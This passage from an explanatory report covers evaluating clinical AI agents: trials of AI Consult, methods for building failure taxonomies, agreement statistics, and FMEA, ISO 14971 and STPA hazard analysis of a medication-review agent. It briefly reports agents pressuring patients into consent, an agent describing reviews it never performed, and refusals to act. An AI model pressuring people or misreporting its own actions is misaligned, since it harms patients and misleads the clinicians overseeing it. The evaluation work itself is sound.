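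Whether an agent makes care safer depends on how often people make wrong decisions without it, so human review of its recommendations does not by itself show that the risk is controlled. Suppose a doctor working alone makes 100 wrong decisions in 1,000 medication reviews. An agent is wrong in 50 of the 1,000 reviews, and the doctor catches only 20 of those errors and also rejects 20 correct recommendations. The 30 missed errors and 20 wrong rejections add up to 50 wrong decisions, half as many as before, although the doctor missed most of the agent's errors.

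Suppose a worse agent is wrong in 300 reviews and the doctor catches 200 of the errors. The doctor's detection rate rises from 40% to 67%. But even if the doctor never rejects good advice, 100 wrong decisions remain, so the agent has brought no benefit.

People can rely too much on a model and still make better decisions with its help. In one study, 46 physicians were less resistant to wrong advice when it came with a supporting citation, but their accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model's help.

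Korom and colleagues made this comparison in ordinary care. Their paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. The published results imply these error rates for the main study period:

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
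| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 31.8% |
| Investigations | 35% | 31% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% |

A hospital that saw only the 49% treatment error rate with the tool might withdraw it, which would return patients to the 57% rate without it. The exact rates are uncertain because pairs of physicians agreed only modestly on what counted as an error (kappa of 0.22 to 0.29). However, random disagreement would usually shrink the difference between the groups rather than create one.

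A more serious limitation is that the physicians rated written records. AI Consult flags missing details, so clinicians who used it may have improved their notes more than their care. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis. Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

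The later trial, by Agweyu and colleagues, enrolled 9,691 patients, randomized 103 clinicians and measured patient outcomes over 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were lower in the AI group (odds ratio 0.77), but the confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes no effect. Notes, diagnoses and treatment plans were again better with the tool. Because treatment rarely failed in either group, a benefit would have been hard to detect. A large benefit in such clinics is unlikely given these results, but a modest one remains possible.

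The result could differ where unaided care is better or worse. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* cautions that researchers still need to test whether the findings apply in richer countries. But doctors there also fall short. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* that rushed physicians routinely write incomplete summaries.

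Unaided performance can also change once people start using a tool. At Penda, the share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult, while it stayed at 45% to 50% among those without it. The clinicians with the tool may have learned to give better care, or learned what to write to avoid an alert. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long-term reliance could instead erode clinicians' skills. Penda could measure the change because it gave the tool to only half its clinicians and ran it silently in the background of the others' visits. A clinic that gives an agent to everyone at once cannot make this comparison.

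## How a taxonomy is built and validated

Published lists of agent failures range from a handful of categories to 65, and two lists can sort the same cases quite differently. A clinic that wants to count its medication-review agent's failures has to choose one of these lists. To choose well, it needs to know where the categories came from and how they were tested.

### Starting from theory or from cases

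A research team can build a taxonomy from theory or from cases. In the first approach, the team derives categories from an existing account of how things go wrong, such as research on human error, and looks for cases that fit. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) uses the second approach. Experts read complete records of AI agents doing research tasks, wrote down every failure they saw, and regrouped their notes until further reading turned up nothing new.

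A taxonomy built from theory can include failures that nobody has seen yet, as Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy did, but it can miss common ones. One built from observed cases stays close to what happens but misses any failure the cases don't contain. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises developers to build categories from their own agents' records, though it notes that evidence for this advice is limited. Its author once used a list that omitted the most common failures in the project's own runs, although public lists already covered related failures.

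Many teams combine categories set in advance with categories drawn from data. Pitre and colleagues fixed six broad categories, then had a language model propose narrower ones from 3,211 failed debates between agents. Descriptions that fit no existing category became candidates for new ones. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) combined categories from earlier benchmarks with patterns in their own agents' runs.

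### Six steps from cases to a codebook

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) describes in detail how to build a taxonomy from cases. It studies systems in which a language model plans a task, calls tools and revises its work.

1. **Collect cases.** They took 397 failure records from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss bugs.
2. **Fix the unit of classification.** They counted "failure episodes", each a single fault with its symptom and context.
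3. **Code openly.** They described the failures in the papers without a fixed list of labels.
4. **Merge and split.** They merged labels that named the same mechanism, and split failures that looked alike but differed in cause, warning signs or remedy.
5. **Write a codebook.** It gives each category a definition, examples and rules for borderline cases.
6. **Recode independently.** A second person labeled a sample without seeing the first person's labels.

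The researchers tested the first draft on the GitHub records. When several records showed a mechanism that the draft lacked, they added a category and rechecked the earlier records. They ended with 65 types of failure. Each GitHub record also has labels for who or what was responsible, the stage of the work and the ability involved.

The choice of cases strongly affects what a list of failure modes contains. Failures of outside tools made up 26.3% of the records from GitHub but 2.8% of those from papers, while planning failures made up 0.7% of the GitHub records and 8.1% of those from papers. Li and colleagues draw no causal conclusions from these differences, because programmers report the failures they can see. A missing ibuprofen warning, for example, would rarely be reported on GitHub because the software runs without an error.

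The unit of counting matters just as much. The 1,196 episodes came from 467 GitHub discussions, so counting discussions instead would have given a total less than half as large. Similarly, a medication review with a false drug fact and a missing warning can be counted as one failed review or as two failures.

Failures with the same symptom belong in different categories if they need different fixes. For example, a tool call can fail because the agent supplied a wrong value or because the outside service was down. A developer should fix the agent in the first case, but changing the agent's reasoning would not help in the second. Li and colleagues therefore put the two in different categories.

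Merging categories poorly leaves two labels for the same failure. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) finds this problem in TRAIL, an earlier taxonomy that lists both "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance". When a model skipped a planned search and answered from memory, annotators gave that act both labels.

### Cohen's kappa

Two coders who label cases at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

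κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two pharmacists each read 100 faulty recommendations and decide whether each of two labels applies.

| | Misapplied rule | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Both apply the label | 45 | 2 |
| Only the first does | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second does | 5 | 5 |
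| Neither does | 45 | 88 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 87% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |

Each pharmacist applies "misapplied rule" to half of the 100 cases. By chance, both would apply it in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases and both would withhold it in another 25%, so the agreement expected by chance (p<sub>e</sub>) is 0.50 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. Each applies "hallucination" to only 7 cases, so p<sub>e</sub> is 0.07² + 0.93², or about 0.87, and kappa falls to about 0.23. The pharmacists still agree on 90 cases, but in 88 of those neither applies the label. At least one of them applies it in 12 cases, and both do in only two.

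Real studies show the same gap between percent agreement and kappa. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), an AI coder and human annotators agreed on 88% of decisions about 17 kinds of error, with a kappa of 0.538. In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026), two AI judges agreed on 80% of decisions about "wrong reasoning", with a kappa of 0.17. In the same study, neither of two human annotators marked a hallucination as the decisive error in any of 12 runs. Expected chance agreement was therefore 100%, which leaves kappa undefined because its formula becomes zero divided by zero.

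A kappa above about 0.6 commonly counts as substantial agreement. Li and colleagues got only 0.3 to 0.4 in a pilot. After they revised the codebook, the second coder's labels for the type of failure matched the original labels with a kappa of 0.65 on 150 GitHub records and 0.72 on 80 records from papers. That coder had practiced on other cases first, so a coder with only the codebook might do worse.

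Builders can use a low kappa to identify which category to repair. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators labeled 536 cases and agreed least on a category covering repeated or stalled progress (kappa = 0.374). The researchers responded with an explicit rule for the boundary of that category.

Failure modes seem harder to label than causes or harms. In *ATBench*, three annotators matched the final label about 85% of the time on average for risk source and for harm, but only 60% to 72% of the time for failure mode. Agreement also depends on when a study measures it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) asked annotators to name the step where each failure began. Before they discussed the cases, they scored 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement. Afterwards they agreed on every case, but only because the procedure required it.

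### Coders who agree and are wrong

High agreement between coders doesn't show that their labels are right, because they can share a mistake. In the NHS medication study, the clinician apparently applied the wrong threshold for prescribing a statin, and a second clinician with the same misconception would have agreed.

Two runs of the same AI judge share the same misconceptions, so they can agree and both be wrong. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that repeated runs of one judge agreed 86% of the time, compared with 76% for different judges. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), an AI judge marked problems in AI-generated stories in five African languages. It chose the same category in repeated runs 87.5% of the time, but its F1 score against human annotators in Hausa was only 0.08 when it had to mark exactly the same passages. Exact matching is a harsh standard, but partial credit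 raised the score only to 0.20.

Several AI judges can also agree with one another and still be wrong. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges scored legal reasoning about human rights cases and ranked the systems similarly, but their scores for individual cases correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). The human scores were also an unreliable standard, since the annotators' exact scores had chance-corrected agreement of just 0.09 to 0.14.

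Using AI coders from different developers may slightly improve agreement with expert labels. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.682 between a mixed panel and the experts, compared with 0.625 for four copies of GPT-5.4. The advantage disappeared when the study required more of the coders to agree before accepting a label.

Agreement on labels also does not account for failures that nobody labeled. For *MASIF* (2026), two people audited 45 runs that an AI judge had already coded and found 21 more failures. Only five of the 21 appeared in both audits, so more auditors would probably have found others.

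### MAST and its reuse elsewhere

Cemri and colleagues published MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, in 2025. Six expert annotators studied seven systems of cooperating agents on more than 200 tasks. They revised their categories through repeated rounds of labeling and reached strong agreement with one another (a kappa of 0.88). The resulting taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in the system's design or instructions, breakdowns between agents, and failures to check the work. An AI annotator matched the experts' labels with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77.

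Other researchers have since tested whether MAST applies in new settings, which agreement alone cannot show. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of models that consult stronger ones, reports 87.5% agreement on the main label for each failed run. It also cautions that several of the modes can occur only when agents exchange messages, so a system without messages will look better on those modes regardless of its quality.

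MAST needs more changes to work for a single agent. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adapts it to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The adaptation keeps "disobey task specification" and removes the failure modes that require a second agent. It replaces breakdowns in communication with failures to carry information from one step to the next. It also adds a category for clicking on the wrong thing, which MAST did not explicitly include.

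Some failure modes change meaning or no longer apply when a taxonomy is used in a different setting. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Three MAST modes, including loss of conversation history, have no counterpart there because the agents share no process. Other acts become ambiguous. For example, withholding a fact may be loyal to one person but a failure for another.

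Li and colleagues mapped their 65 types onto MAST and found that 63% of their GitHub episodes belonged to types without a MAST equivalent. They then inspected 50 episodes and judged that MAST could not express 39 of them, compared with 33 according to the mapping. The two methods gave the same result for only 36 episodes, so even assessing what a taxonomy covers requires judgment. MAST, however, makes finer distinctions than their taxonomy about how agents coordinate.

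### How 136 hallucinations became 48

*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski et al., 2026) tested agents on US healthcare administration. The agents requested an insurer's approval for treatments, reviewed such requests for the insurer, or contacted patients about care programs. Thirty combinations of model and software attempted each of the 75 tasks three times, and 5,886 of the 6,750 runs failed.

| Main failure | Share of failed runs |
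|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | 35.4% |
| Required step not completed | 23.3% |
| Timeout, loop or refusal to act | 15.6% |
| Misread policy | 13.2% |
| Wrong or malformed tool call | 10.7% |
| Fault in the test system | 1.0% |
| Hallucination | 0.8% |

Fixed rules applied to the software's logs labeled the clearest failures. For each of the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 summarized what went wrong, and a program sorted the summaries by their wording. This process flagged 136 runs as possible hallucinations, and Claude then reread each in full. It could keep the label only if the agent's statement contradicted the input or had no support in it, and it had to quote the record as proof. Claude kept the label for 48 runs and moved the other 88 to the clinical reasoning category.

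Recorded consent illustrates the difference between hallucination and undue pressure. If an agent records that a patient agreed to join a program when the patient never did, the entry is a hallucination. If the patient refused at first and gave in after repeated pressure, the entry is accurate, and the fault lies in how the agent obtained consent. A hospital would want different remedies for the two failures. Searching the transcript for a "yes" could catch the hallucination but would miss the pressure, because the patient did eventually agree.

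The recheck lowered the share of failures classified as hallucinations from 2.3% to 0.8%, although the agents' behavior had not changed. A published rate based on unverified flags could therefore be nearly three times too high under a strict definition of hallucination.

The strict figure is probably too low, though, because the recheck could only remove hallucination labels, and nobody reread the other 5,750 failures for missed hallucinations. In one published case, Grok 4.3 described sending a cataract request through a nurse's and a doctor's review but had not used any tools. This fits the paper's definition of a fabricated tool result, yet the paper counts no hallucinations among insurer-side reviews. Each run also has only one main label, so a run in which the agent invents a fact and then runs out of time counts as a timeout.

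The definition of a hallucination can change the reported rate much more than checking does. *LexAgentHallu* counts legal reasoning errors as hallucinations. A study that likewise counted clinical reasoning errors and misread policies would report hallucinations in 49.4% of the same failed runs. To compare two published rates, a hospital needs to know which errors each study counted as hallucinations, whether each rate is per statement, answer or failed run, and whether anyone searched the unflagged cases.

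Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to judge whether runs passed, and they checked its decisions in three ways. Its three votes agreed with an average kappa of 0.87, which they call a stability check, not validation. A healthcare worker agreed with Claude on 66 of 69 decisions across nine runs (kappa 0.71). A different model, GLM-5.2, regraded three of the agents. The score of the best one, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 28.0% to 21.8%, while the score of an agent running on GPT-5.5 stayed at 20.9%. Claude may have favored its own model family, but three agents are too few to tell. These checks covered only pass/fail decisions, so they provide no evidence about the failure labels.

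### Tests beyond agreement

A good taxonomy should cover failures that its makers had not seen. Li and colleagues froze their codebook and then coded 69 failures from 12 newer studies. All but one fitted an existing type. This is weaker evidence of coverage than it seems, because the 65 types include catch-all codes for failures with a clear source but an unclear mechanism, and some of the 68 matches may have been assigned to those codes. The new failures also came only from papers, not from GitHub.

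Pitre and colleagues ran a more demanding test. Annotators described what went wrong in 200 failed debates before they had seen any categories, and 93.4% of the errors they described fitted a specific label. This guards against coders noticing only what the list tells them to look for. (The 695-incident study did something similar when it searched for missed incidents and found that all 23 fitted its modes.)

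A large catch-all class means that a taxonomy covers many cases without classifying them specifically. In the GitHub records, the general code for failures outside the agent was the third most common type, with 77 episodes, or 6.4%. Coders could use it only when the evidence didn't support a more specific code, so it mainly reflects bug reports with little detail. If it contained well-documented cases, the taxonomy would be missing a category.

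Labels are more useful if they predict which failures matter. In Pitre and colleagues' comparison, agents agreed too early in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones, while errors in using tools or evidence were about equally common in both (38% and 39%). If a developer has time to monitor only one of these, early agreement is the better one to monitor. Their model could also predict early agreement one round before it began (AUROC 0.75). However, failure in this study meant a wrong exam answer, which is not a measure of harm. Asgari and colleagues' count of major errors came closer to measuring harm, while neither Li and colleagues' list nor *χ-Bench* grades severity.

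The most relevant test for a clinic is whether a failure's label changes how it should be fixed. Li and colleagues examined 50 GitHub episodes from the largest cluster in their data and found a visible fix for 17. Ten of these failures were labeled as external, and developers fixed all ten outside the agent. The other seven were labeled as the agent's fault, and developers fixed four of them inside the agent. The label therefore matched the location of the fix in 14 of 17 cases, but the coders could read about the fix when they assigned the label, which may explain much of the match.

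The main schemes compare as follows.

| Scheme | Unit | Evidence | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | Run by a team of agents | More than 200 tasks on seven systems | Kappa of 0.88 between experts; reuse in new settings |
| Li and colleagues | Single fault | 397 records from papers, 1,196 from GitHub | Kappa of 0.61 to 0.79 between people; 68 of 69 new cases fitted |
| Chen and colleagues (*χ-Bench*) | Failed run, one main label | 5,886 failed runs | Strict recheck of flagged hallucinations only |
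| Pitre and colleagues | Failed debate, several labels | 3,211 failed debates | People described errors before seeing the labels |
| *ATBench* | Unsafe run, three labels | Constructed test cases | Three people recoded 50 runs |
| Wang and colleagues | Reported incident, several labels | 695 public incidents | Kappa of 0.74 to 0.93; 23 missed incidents fitted |
| Microsoft (2025) | Kind of failure | Attacks on its own agents, expert opinion | Review inside the company; a year of attacks on agents in use |

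### Whether the categories are arbitrary

A skeptic could object that all these lists are arbitrary, because nothing in the agents' behavior requires exactly 14 modes, as in MAST, or 65 types, as in Li and colleagues. High agreement between annotators does not rule this out, since two people can learn to apply any sufficiently clear rule. For example, if they sorted faulty recommendations by word count, they could agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1.

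A taxonomy can be good or bad for a stated purpose, and people can test this. Sorting failures by the recommendation's word count would not help a clinic prevent the next error, but separating misread rules from misapplied ones could. The clinic might fix a misreading by showing the agent the exact wording, which would do little for an agent that already quotes the rule correctly. The same distinction may be useless to a bank that only needs to add up its losses.

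The same coders can match expert labels more closely with one list of categories than with another. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies* changed only the list, keeping the same panel of AI coders and the same instructions. The panel's agreement with expert labels was a kappa of 0.516 with TRAIL's 20 categories and 0.682 with 29 categories derived from agents' runs. Both figures measure agreement on three broad areas of failure, so they don't establish that the narrower labels are reliable.

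The reply is weaker in practice, because few researchers have tested whether labels lead to better repairs. Li and colleagues leave for future work whether their labels help engineers more than the symptom alone. A clinic could run a small test by giving one group of developers the faulty medication reviews with labels and another group the same reviews without them, then counting how many errors each group's fixes prevent on new patients' records. If the labels made no difference, the clinic could drop them, even if its coders agreed well on which ones to apply.

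## From failure modes to hazard analysis

A clinic that has collected and labeled an agent's faulty medication reviews still has to decide which failures to prevent first. The most common failure may do far less harm than one that hasn't happened yet. Hazard analysis means tracing the ways an agent's advice could injure someone and judging how much each one matters.

### The ISO 14971 sequence

*A Multiassessment and Multiprofessional Agents Approach for Medical Chatbot Risk Estimation* describes ISO 14971, the medical-device standard, as a framework for identifying risks, estimating and evaluating them, adding controls, and monitoring whether the controls work. The table applies these steps to the medication-review agent, using invented figures.

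| Step | What the maker does | In the medication review |
|---|---|---|
| Identify hazards | Lists what could injure someone and how people could be exposed to it | Gabapentin at a dose too high for the patient's kidneys |
| Estimate risk | Estimates how probable and how severe each harm is | Wrong advice in 1 review in 500, and a serious fall for 1 in 50 of those patients |
| Evaluate risk | Compares the estimate with a limit it chose in advance | 1 serious fall in 25,000 reviews, against a limit of 1 in 100,000 |
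| Control risk | Changes the design, adds a protection or warns users | Software compares every proposed dose with the latest kidney test |
| Judge residual risk | Decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable | The comparison doesn't help if the latest test is two years old |

The maker may have to repeat the sequence, because a control can create a new hazard. For example, if the dose comparison produces too many false alarms, doctors may start to dismiss all alarms.

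A taxonomy of failures helps at the first two steps. During identification, the team uses it as a checklist, considering what a hallucination, a misapplied rule or an omission would look like in each task the agent performs. *TRIAGE*, which covers the evaluation of diagnostic AI, describes this as mapping a model's error modes to clinical hazards. The checklist can miss failures outside its categories, and a general-purpose model makes identification harder because it can produce advice that nobody planned for. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that such general capabilities conflict with the EU's established approach to device risk.

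The taxonomy defines which errors to count during estimation. An overall error rate, such as 5% of reviews, is little use for estimating harm because it counts a wrong page number and a wrong dose equally. A rate for one failure mode is more useful, but it needs to be calculated from the reviews where that failure could occur. For example, an agent can wrongly stop a drug prescribed by a specialist only if the patient takes one. If 50 patients in 1,000 do and the agent makes this mistake with five of them, the rate is 0.5% of all reviews but 10% of the reviews where the mistake was possible. A clinic with a larger share of such patients should start from the 10% rate.

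### Why test counts are not deployment rates

The NHS medication study found overconfidence in 51 of 277 patients' cases, or 18%. A clinic can't use that figure as its expected rate because the sample wasn't representative. Normand and colleagues drew a third of the original 300 patients from people whose records matched a known sign of unsafe prescribing, such as a beta-blocker for someone with asthma. Only about 4% of the 200,000 patients in the test population had such a record. Another third had no such sign but were matched to the first group for age, sex, number of prescriptions and recent contact with their doctor.

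This selection can change the measured rate considerably. Suppose an agent is overconfident with 30% of patients who take many drugs and 5% of everyone else. A sample with equal numbers of each gives a rate of 17.5%, but in a clinic where one patient in ten takes many drugs, the same agent's rate is 7.5%.

Normand and colleagues corrected for selection when they estimated how many patients need a change to their medicines. The figure was 74.4% in the sample and 41.5% after they reweighted a randomly chosen subset to match the wider population. They did not reweight the reasons for failure. The rate of overconfidence is probably lower than 18% in ordinary patients, since the model's average score fell from 0.83 for patients on up to four medicines to 0.65 for those on 15 or more. But the rate could be higher in a clinic that uses an agent mainly for patients on many medicines.

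### An FMEA for the medication-review agent

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team maps a process step by step, lists the ways each step can fail and gives each failure three scores, usually from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence is how often the failure happens. Detection is how hard it is to notice the failure before it does harm, so a high score is bad. The product of the three is the risk priority number:

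Risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The scores below are invented, but the failures resemble ones in the NHS study.

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a false drug composition | 7 | 3 | 2 | 42 |
| Advises stopping a specialist's drug without consulting the specialist | 8 | 6 | 7 | 336 |
| Does not recommend a needed test | 8 | 5 | 9 | 360 |

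The false composition ranks lowest, mainly because a doctor can look up what a tablet contains. A real example of the second failure involved methotrexate, a drug for rheumatic disease that only specialists prescribe. The model correctly identified a possible interaction with the patient's painkiller but advised withholding the methotrexate, which could have brought back a serious illness. This error is harder to notice than a false composition because the interaction is real and the advice looks cautious.

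The missing test, such as a regular liver test for a patient on methotrexate, ranks highest. Without the detection score, it would rank second (40 against 48). Its top rank therefore depends on the judgment that an omission is harder to notice than bad advice.

### Problems with multiplying scores

Very different risks can have the same product of severity, occurrence and detection scores. A failure with scores of 10, 1 and 6 gets 60, and so does one with scores of 3, 5 and 4. The first is rare but could kill a patient, while the second is a fairly common nuisance. There are 24 combinations of scores that give 60.

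A deeper problem is that the scores are ordinal. They put failures in order but do not measure the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose the clinic relabels its detection scale so that level 9 becomes 8 and level 7 stays the same. The missing test is still harder to notice than the bad advice about a specialist's drug, but its product falls from 360 to 320, below the other failure's 336. The relabeling alone has reversed their ranking.

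Small disagreements between experts also grow when their scores are multiplied. If one pharmacist scores the missing test one point lower on every scale and another scores it one point higher, their products are 224 and 540. Published analyses often omit such differences. In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, two physicists scored each failure independently, and the team then agreed on final scores without recording how much the original scores had differed.

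Overlapping categories make the scores even harder to interpret. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* (Waseem, Ul Islam and colleagues, 2025) gives "data corruption" scores of 8, 6 and 8, for a product of 384, and "data integrity issues" scores of 9, 8 and 3, for a product of 216. The second category includes unnoticed corruption, yet its detection score of 3 means "easily detectable" on the paper's scale. A hospital using this list would rank the same corrupted record differently depending on which label it chose.

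The choice of scorer can matter even more. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) studied software that automatically plans radiotherapy. Team members used four language models to suggest and score ways the process could fail. The team removed duplicates and vague or irrelevant items from the 190 suggestions, leaving 79 failures that earlier expert analyses had not listed. The team then scored these itself.

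| Average score | Language models | Expert team |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Occurrence | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Detection | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Product | 110 | 36 |

The models' average was about three times the experts' for the same failures. Part of the gap arose because the team kept the higher product when two models suggested the same failure. The comparison doesn't establish which scores were right, since nobody measured how often the failures occurred.

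The highest-ranked failure in that study was skipping a quality check because users assumed the software had already done it. An earlier analysis had listed a similar failure, but Nair and colleagues count theirs as new because it came from confusion about roles, whereas the earlier one came from too much trust in the software. Under the definitions used here, these are two causes of one failure mode. A team that doesn't separate causes from modes can therefore lengthen its list without finding a new way the process can fail.

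Teams also have to decide how many failure modes to act on. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports that published analyses of radiosurgery list 86 to 409 failure modes, and that teams have chosen to act on anywhere from the top 5% to all of them. A common cutoff is a product of 125, which would exclude the rare but deadly failure that scored 60.

Some teams add a rule that prevents a low occurrence score from hiding a severe failure. In *Use of failure mode and effects analysis for risk analysis*, a study of how trial drugs are handled, the team acted on every failure with the highest severity score, whatever the product of its scores. *Investigating the Effect of Hospital Infection Control Informatization* adds a lookup table from the car industry that assigns high, medium or low priority to each combination of scores. Both methods still depend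 on the experts' scores.

ISO 14971 does not seem to require multiplying likelihood by severity to calculate risk. *Normalized risk-based evaluation of machine learning–based classification models* describes risk under the standard as that product. Greenlight Guru's *Understanding ISO 14971 Medical Device Risk Management* defines it only as a "combination" of the two, which would also allow a grid that sets a limit for each level of severity.

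Probabilities, unlike scores, can be multiplied meaningfully. Suppose the agent wrongly advises stopping a specialist's drug in 1 review in 200, doctors sign 40% of those recommendations, and 5% of the affected patients suffer serious harm. The expected rate is:

1/200 × 0.40 × 0.05 = 1 serious harm per 10,000 reviews

A clinic can check each of these figures against its records and compare the result with the harm that occurs without the agent, but it can't do either with a score of 336. A new agent has no records, so scores may be the only way to sort a long list at first. The clinic should replace the scores with measured rates as it collects data. Attacks are an exception, because past rates are a poor guide to what an attacker will do.

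### Frequent errors and serious errors

In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) tested whether the model with the lowest hallucination rate is the safest in orthodontics, as a clinic that measures only that rate might assume. Five models answered the same 100 questions without access to tools. The researchers put 45 false premises into the questions, such as a bracket system that doesn't exist, so any confident elaboration on them had to be wrong.

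They then sorted the errors into three tiers according to what a clinician might do after reading them:

- **Clinical** errors could change a treatment. They include invented treatment protocols, superseded advice and wrong numbers.
- **Operational** errors waste time or money, as when a clinician tries to order an invented device.
- **Epistemic** errors make advice harder to check. They include citations that nobody can find and discoveries credited to the wrong person.

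Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained at least one hallucination, but only 65 (13.0%) had an error in the clinical tier.

| Model | Any hallucination | Clinical tier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 16% |

Allaf and Ozcan conclude that the two measures rank the models differently, but only DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o change places. The gap between the best and worst models changes more, from 27 percentage points on all hallucinations to six on clinical ones. The study was too small to distinguish any two models on the clinical measure.

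Citations explain most of the wider gap. Llama gave an average of 10.8 citations per answer, and a database search found no record for 48.9% of them. Claude gave an average of 3.0, with no record for 15.8%. A hospital that compared these models by overall hallucination rate would mostly be comparing how they cite sources.

The overall rate also includes failures of the checking software. In 78 answers, the only "hallucination" was a citation whose database lookup had failed, so nobody knew whether the source existed. Without those answers, the rate falls to 74.2%. An automated rule also flagged 53 answers for unsupported figures, but the two authors judged that only nine contained a wrong figure.

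The 13% is not a firm estimate, because Allaf and Ozcan assigned severity to types of error rather than to individual answers. They count every invented protocol as clinical and every invented device as operational, even though a clinician who planned treatment around a nonexistent device could harm a patient. Moving invented devices into the clinical tier raises the share to 24.8%, and the broadest definition they tried raises it to 43.6%. No clinician outside the study rated how dangerous any answer was. The invented premises in the questions also make the rates a poor guide to errors on ordinary questions.

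The audit still shows a problem with any FMEA that has a single row for "hallucination". The team would probably take its occurrence score from false citations, which are common, and its severity score from invented treatments, which are dangerous. Multiplying these scores would then rate a failure that is both common and dangerous, which may not exist. Separate rows would avoid this. Severity also depends on the setting. An untraceable citation may only waste a dentist's time, but a lawyer who files one in court has already misled the judge.

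### STPA step by step

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the losses people want to prevent and works back to the instructions that could cause them, whereas an FMEA starts from the ways parts of a process can fail. STPA's developers treat safety as a matter of control. They argue that accidents often happen even when every part works as designed, because nobody gave the right instruction or had the information to give it. The four steps below follow *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report* (Thomas, Kim and colleagues, 2025) and apply STPA to the medication-review agent.

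**1. Naming the losses and hazards.** One loss is serious injury to a patient. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions, such as a patient taking a blood thinner and ibuprofen together. Under ISO 14971, ibuprofen itself would be the hazard and taking it would be exposure, so a team that uses both methods needs to translate between the two definitions.

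The second step is to draw the **control structure**, a diagram of who or what gives instructions and what information comes back. The agent advises the doctor, the doctor prescribes for the patient, and the patient reports symptoms. Above them, the clinic's managers decide which guideline the agent uses and how long a doctor has for each review.

**3. Find the unsafe control actions.** A control action is an instruction, and the team considers four ways each one could be unsafe. The doctor can refuse a recommendation, so it isn't strictly an instruction, but Thomas and colleagues treat an alert as a control action, and it makes sense to treat advice the same way.

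| Unsafe action | In the medication review | Closest class of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Advice missing | The agent doesn't advise stopping ibuprofen when the patient takes apixaban | Omission |
| Advice harmful | It advises more gabapentin when her kidneys work poorly | Hallucinated fact or misapplied rule |
| Wrong time or order | It advises stopping a contraceptive before another is in place | Misapplied rule |
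| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It stops asking for kidney tests after three months, although she still needs them | Omission, or a misapplied rule if it continues too long |

The contraceptive example comes from the NHS study, where the model correctly identified that a patient's pill was less effective for her but would have left her without protection while she discussed alternatives. None of the seven classes of failure used here is specifically about timing, so someone using them as a checklist could overlook such a mistake. The fourth type applies only to instructions that continue over time, so it applies to an agent that monitors a patient for months. *Hazard Analysis of Health Information Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (Kim, 2025) marks it as not applicable to creating an alert for a lab test, because that happens once.

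**4. Write loss scenarios.** The team works out why each unsafe action could happen, or why a safe one might have no effect. Thomas and colleagues group the scenarios by where control breaks down. For the ibuprofen warning, the four groups could look like this:

- **The controller:** the record lists ibuprofen, but the agent ignores it.
- **The information it receives:** the patient buys ibuprofen in a shop, so it never enters the record.
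- **The path of the instruction:** the agent writes the warning, but the software displays only the first five items and the warning is sixth.
- **The controlled process:** the doctor tells the patient to stop, but she continues with a cold remedy that also contains ibuprofen.

The remaining classes of failure mostly belong in this step, as causes of unsafe advice or reasons people accept it. A misread blood test can cause errors in the agent's later steps, an attacker can alter the record, and a confident tone can persuade a doctor not to check the advice.

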